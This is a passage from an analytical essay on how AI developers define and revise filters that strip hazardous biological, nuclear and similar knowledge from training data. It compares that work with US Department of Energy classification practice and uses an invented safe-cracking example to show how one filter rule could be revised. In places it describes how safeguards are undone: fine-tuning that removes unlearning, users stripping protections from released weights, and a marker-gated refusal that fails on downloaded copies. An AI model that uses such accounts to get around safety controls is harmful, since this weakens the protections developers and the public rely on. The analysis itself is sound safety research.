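Companies that filter the training text of commercial models also need a definition, but few publish it. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several developers had mentioned filtering but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Stella Biderman, a member of the team, told Fortune (2025) that the companies were "incredibly secretive" about training because of competition and copyright risks.

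Fortune also quoted OpenAI's notes on gpt-oss, a model whose weights, or parameters, OpenAI had released for anyone to download. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered out hazardous biological knowledge by reusing its existing filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. Reusing a filter saves work, but any outdated judgement in its definition carries over to the new model unless somebody re-examines it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found one implementation of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. The fault may have been in the definition, the classifier or something else in the training.

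In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), another developer listed only broad categories, such as personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. It planned to add "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". If each harm gets its own detector, the developer can revise one without changing the others, as DOE can revise individual topics in a guide.

Some developers of biology models use a simpler rule. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Like the line that Narath's group drew at an atomic number, these boundaries are clear enough that two people applying them would produce nearly the same list.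 They are also crude, because many of the excluded viruses are harmless to people. The rule would need little updating unless researchers found a serious hazard outside the excluded group.

*BioTIER* (2026) comes closest to a graded specification. It argues that the lack of a clear definition of hazardous information is a major obstacle to good safeguards. Its experts divided biological content into three tiers: rare knowledge connected with catastrophic risks at the top, knowledge with both good and harmful uses in the middle, and ordinary biology, including subjects close to the boundary, at the bottom. They also wrote 542 test prompts to go with the tiers. *BioTIER* proposes that AI developers could use the high-risk subset either to train models to refuse questions or to exclude text from training.

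A graded scheme could help developers avoid filtering too much. A filter either keeps a document or removes it, so it cannot give a subject partial protection the way a "Confidential" marking does. But a developer could filter only the top tier and train the model to refuse requests about the middle one, since refusals are easier to change later.

DOE has already helped an AI company define hazards, though for a classifier of conversations rather than a filter for training text. Staff at DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would help with nuclear weapons. They gave the company a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic reported that NNSA had prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic turned the list into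 a classifier, tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, and had NNSA check the results. When the company announced the project in August 2025, it was already using the classifier on a limited part of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas Anthropic describes nuclear conversations of any kind as rare in real use. If there were 400 prompts, only about 110 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 3 per cent of ordinary nuclear conversations could still have flagged none of them.

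Once people started using the classifier, the news changed what it flagged, as with the basketball article. Events in the Middle East led many users to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of these conversations as dangerous. A further step that reviewed flagged conversations in groups identified them as harmless.

### What protectability means for public text

Unlike DOE classification, which covers facts the public does not have, training-data filters mostly remove public text. Leaving a paper out of a model's training does not stop anyone from reading it. By the standard of Narath's group, most of this text is not protectable. DOE reported the group's view that there is little value in trying to protect scientific information found in learned journals, though the details of how to use it may be protectable.

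The main argument for filtering anyway is that a model can gather scattered information and explain it. To use a hundred specialised papers, someone without scientific training would have to find them, understand the vocabulary, work out which claims were sound and fit them together. A model trained on those papers could do much of this in reply to a plain question. Preparing the WMDP questions and collections of papers cost more than $200,000, which suggests that gathering and sorting public material can be a real obstacle. O'Brien's team thought that someone trying to undo a filter might struggle more to find good text than to pay for the computing. DOE and the Department of Defense acted on a similar idea when they planned extra controls for documents that compiled weapon design information.

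This argument has a weakness, because a filtered model can still use information in the text it is given. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well. Many AI systems can now search the web, so such a model could find the abstract itself. The team replied that the model then probably adds little, because the person could have done the same search. This is convincing when the answer is in one abstract, but less so when it is scattered over fifty papers, since a model that searches, reads and combines them does the work that filtering was meant to prevent. However, a filtered model might not be able to work out what to search for, and the experiment did not test this because the team supplied the right passage.

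Models can also learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recalled that GPT-2, a 2019 model, picked up some basic French from short phrases in English web pages. It is therefore difficult to keep a model from learning a fact that appears in thousands of ordinary documents, and trying would also remove a lot of harmless text. A fact confined to a few specialised papers is much easier to remove. O'Brien's team suggested that filtering works for precise knowledge of this kind but not for general tendencies, such as abusive language, which a model can learn from almost anything.

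For a filter, protectability is how much removing a subject from the training data makes it harder for people to get useful help with it from a model. It depends on how rare the subject is in ordinary text and on whether other models offer the same help. If one developer removes a subject while another releases an equally capable model trained on it, the filter achieves little. Secrecy about gas centrifuges had a similar weakness because it depended on several governments protecting the same facts.

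This changes the reasons for revising a topic. DOE has to ask whether outsiders have learned a fact, but a filter writer already knows they have. The filter writer needs to ask whether the fact has become too common to be worth removing, whether newer models can work it out from the remaining data, and whether it still contributes to a serious harm.

### Which of DOE's methods carry over

| DOE's method | Does it suit a filter? | What would have to change |
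|---|---|---|
| A recorded reason for each topic | Yes | The reason should name the harm that a model's help would make more likely |
| Keystones | Yes | Experts need to define them before anyone trains a classifier |
| Links between topics | Yes | The filter must record which topic caused each removal |
| Change history | Yes | Each model needs a note of the version its developer used |
| Bulletins | Partly | They can change the screening of conversations at once, but not what a model has learned |
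| Challenges from users | Poorly | Experts have to sample the removed documents instead |
| Fixed review dates | Partly | Reviews should come before major training runs |
| Event triggers | Yes | Events include major news, new discoveries and new abilities such as web search |
| Independent review | Yes | Reviewers may need access to a restricted version of the rules |

Recorded reasons matter more for a filter than for a guide, because a person applying a guide can notice when a rule looks absurd. In O'Brien's system, each term was on the list because an AI model had classified it as relevant and hazardous papers supplied at least 40 per cent of its occurrences. Anyone could recalculate that percentage years later, but they would not learn from it what harm the term was meant to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that whether a text is harmful also depends on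 context, so the recorded reason should describe the context the experts had in mind.

Recorded reasons also protect against misuse of the filter. *Position* (2026) points out that censors could use alignment methods to remove historical events or viewpoints from what a model knows. Keyword lists work for particular facts, and classifiers can remove more abstract ideas. A developer that has to record how a topic helps people make a weapon will find it harder to add one that merely embarrasses a government. DOE's rule against using classification to hide mistakes has the same purpose.

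Keystones and links need records that current filters may not keep. A DOE classifier can name the guide topic behind a decision, but a single harmfulness score like the one in Chen's study does not directly identify the documents that depended on a particular judgement. The best time to fix this is when the filter first runs, when the developer can save the topic beside each document it removes. According to the Department of Energy's *2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review Final Report* (2022), DOE produces its guides in a machine-readable format but has no electronic tool for marking documents. A filter developer automates the marking, so it could keep far more complete records than DOE with little extra work.

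Keystones can be wrong too, and DOE revised its own list of them in 2022. Filter writers can test their keystones in a way that DOE could not. In *Bergson* (2026), researchers trained O'Brien's strictly filtered model on another 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP papers, and estimated how much each token had helped it answer the hazardous questions. Filtering out the tokens with the highest estimates raised the model's error measure by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens chosen at random. If such a test showed that the text covered by a keystone contributed almost nothing to the hazardous ability, the experts would have good reason to loosen that keystone. However, the test would miss any harm that its questions did not cover.

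User challenges are harder to reproduce for training-data filters. DOE's classifiers notice a bad rule because it interferes with their work, but nobody works with the documents a filter has removed. A student who gets a poor answer about a vaccine cannot tell whether the developer filtered the subject or the model is weak at it. The closest substitute is to have specialists regularly read a random sample of the removed documents. O'Brien's team looked at only a few from each source and still found obvious mistakes. People outside biology should read samples too, since a virologist is unlikely to look for sports articles removed by mistake.

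Changes to a filter take effect only at the next major training run, so reviews should be timed to that run and must start well before it. If revising the rules took as long as it did at DOE, a developer might train several models with the old rules in the meantime. Some events should prompt an earlier review, such as a pandemic that fills the news with scientific terms or an update that lets models search the web. For the filters in the experiments, such events would have been more useful triggers than any fixed interval.

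Outside reviewers of a filter do not need clearances because the documents are public. But a precise specification lists the most dangerous public knowledge, and publishing it would save someone much of the work of finding that knowledge. O'Brien's team did not release the text that its filter removed. The team explained on the web page for the project, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, that it could be fairly open about its data and results because the knowledge was only a harmless stand-in for real hazards. A developer filtering real hazards could publish the keystones, the general reasons and the amount of text removed for each topic, and show the detailed rules to a few outside experts. NNSA's work with Anthropic shows that a government agency and a company can divide sensitive material in this way, though in that case the agency both wrote the definition and checked the result, and an independent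 reviewer should have done neither.

### Changes reach only the next model

When DOE declassifies a fact, reviewers with the new classification guide can apply the change the same day, even to old documents. But revising a training-data filter does not change a developer's existing models, which were trained on text selected by the earlier version and may stay in use for years. Each model therefore needs a record of its filter version. Without one, nobody could later tell whether the model was ignorant of a subject because the developer had filtered that subject out.

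Loosening a rule is the easier correction, because the developer can include the excluded text in the next training run or train an existing model further on it. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, which they took to mean that a developer could restore removed knowledge fairly efficiently, while an outsider without its resources would still find this expensive. But safeguards that are harder for attackers to undo may also be harder for the developer to correct. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model to predict such text badly. At one billion parameters, restoring the model's medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. A developer that had included a harmless subject by mistake might need a similar increase in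 text to restore it.

Tightening a rule is much harder. Once a model has learned something, methods for removing the knowledge usually fail after a little fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of text. O'Brien's team reported that earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, while their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. A company that runs its model on its own servers can still block certain conversations or withdraw the model. If it has released the weights, nobody can recall all the copies, and people can remove the safeguards the company added.

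DOE cannot undo releasing too much information, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot undo filtering too little once the weights are public. The developer therefore has good reason to lean towards filtering more before a release. But the same reasoning applies before every release, so the list of filtered topics would grow each time unless someone also had the job of taking topics off it. DOE's officials faced a similar tendency for restrictions to accumulate, and the reviews were partly meant to counter it.

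Rerunning a filter takes a modest but not trivial amount of computation. O'Brien's team calculated that building and running their most thorough version took 0.83 per cent as many operations as training the model. However, the filtering occupied 80 processors for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training. The two measures may differ because much of the work was matching words, which left the processors idle. If developers recorded the topic that led to each removal, they could recheck only the documents affected by a revision.

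Some developers may prefer to keep the knowledge in the model. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer hazardous questions only when a marker was present and to refuse otherwise. The developer's software inserts the marker, and a user who pastes it into a question still gets a refusal. Changing which users receive the marker could take just a day and would not require retraining. But the dangerous knowledge stays in the model, as the researchers acknowledged, and anyone running a downloaded copy could insert the marker themselves. The method therefore suits models that stay on a developer's servers, which have the least need for filters.

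### Revising one keystone

In an invented example, a company filters text that would help burglars open safes. Its specification has 30 keystones, one of which is the method of opening a Harrow safe without the combination. The maker has now replaced nearly all its Harrow safes, which the specification lists as a reason to reconsider that keystone. The company's experts decide to loosen the keystone.

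The experts follow the links from the keystone and find five dependent topics. The removal log lists 40,000 documents flagged under these topics, out of 10 million in the collection. The experts draw 400 of the flagged documents at random and judge each against the whole specification, so a document about a Harrow safe stays out if it also explains how to open something else. They judge 340 of the 400, or 85 per cent, to be harmless. At that rate, about 34,000 of the 40,000 documents should be returned, with a margin of error of about 1,400.

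The sample tells the experts how many documents are harmless but not which ones. If they returned everything, about 6,000 hazardous documents would come back too. They therefore look at the results by topic:

| Topic | Documents flagged | In the sample | Judged hazardous | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair manuals | 12,000 | 120 | 2 | Return |
| Patents | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | Return |
| Court reports | 8,000 | 80 | 1 | Return |
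| Locksmiths' course notes | 6,000 | 60 | 20 | Split the topic |
| Designs shared with newer safes | 4,000 | 40 | 36 | Keep out |

Removing the first three topics from the filter returns 30,000 documents to the training data. The experts find that the course notes are hazardous only when they cover a later model, so they rewrite that topic and recover about 4,000 more. The last topic stays in the filter because a method that opened the old safes also opens some new ones. Perhaps 400 of the returned manuals, patents and court reports will be hazardous, and the experts have to decide whether to accept that or have a classifier check all 30,000.

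At five minutes a document, the experts need about 33 hours to label the sample. Without links, they would have to search everything the filter had removed. If it had removed 800,000 documents, or 8 per cent of the collection, a random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 from the five topics, too few to support a decision about any of them.

The company writes down what it decided and why, and the change takes effect when it trains its next model. It also has to look for hazards the filter missed, which won't appear in a sample of removed documents. For example, someone may have published a description of how to open the replacement safes that matches none of the existing topics.

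### Whether nuclear secrecy is too different

A sceptic could argue that people who build filters have nothing to learn from DOE's experience and should run more experiments instead. DOE protects a limited body of facts that the government mostly produced itself. It trains and tests the people who apply its rules, and those who break the rules face legal penalties. Filter developers are private companies that remove public text using programs with a known error rate. They can also train one model with the filter and one without and measure the difference, whereas DOE never found out whether keeping a particular topic secret had delayed anyone.

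These differences rule out borrowing DOE's decisions about what to protect, and they make experiments the better guide to whether a filter works. But the recurring failures in the DOE record came from applying general rules to a huge number of documents while the world changed, and had little to do with nuclear physics. The basketball article shows that filters can already fail in the same way.

An experiment can show that a model has lost an ability only if someone thinks to test for it. A new employee also can't learn from an experiment why a topic was on the list, but DOE's records include the reason. There is little evidence that these records help, because DOE has not published any comparison of topics that had good records with topics that did not. A company that develops filters could test this by giving two teams the same outdated specification, with the reasons and links included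 for only one of them, and seeing which team corrects it faster and with fewer mistakes.
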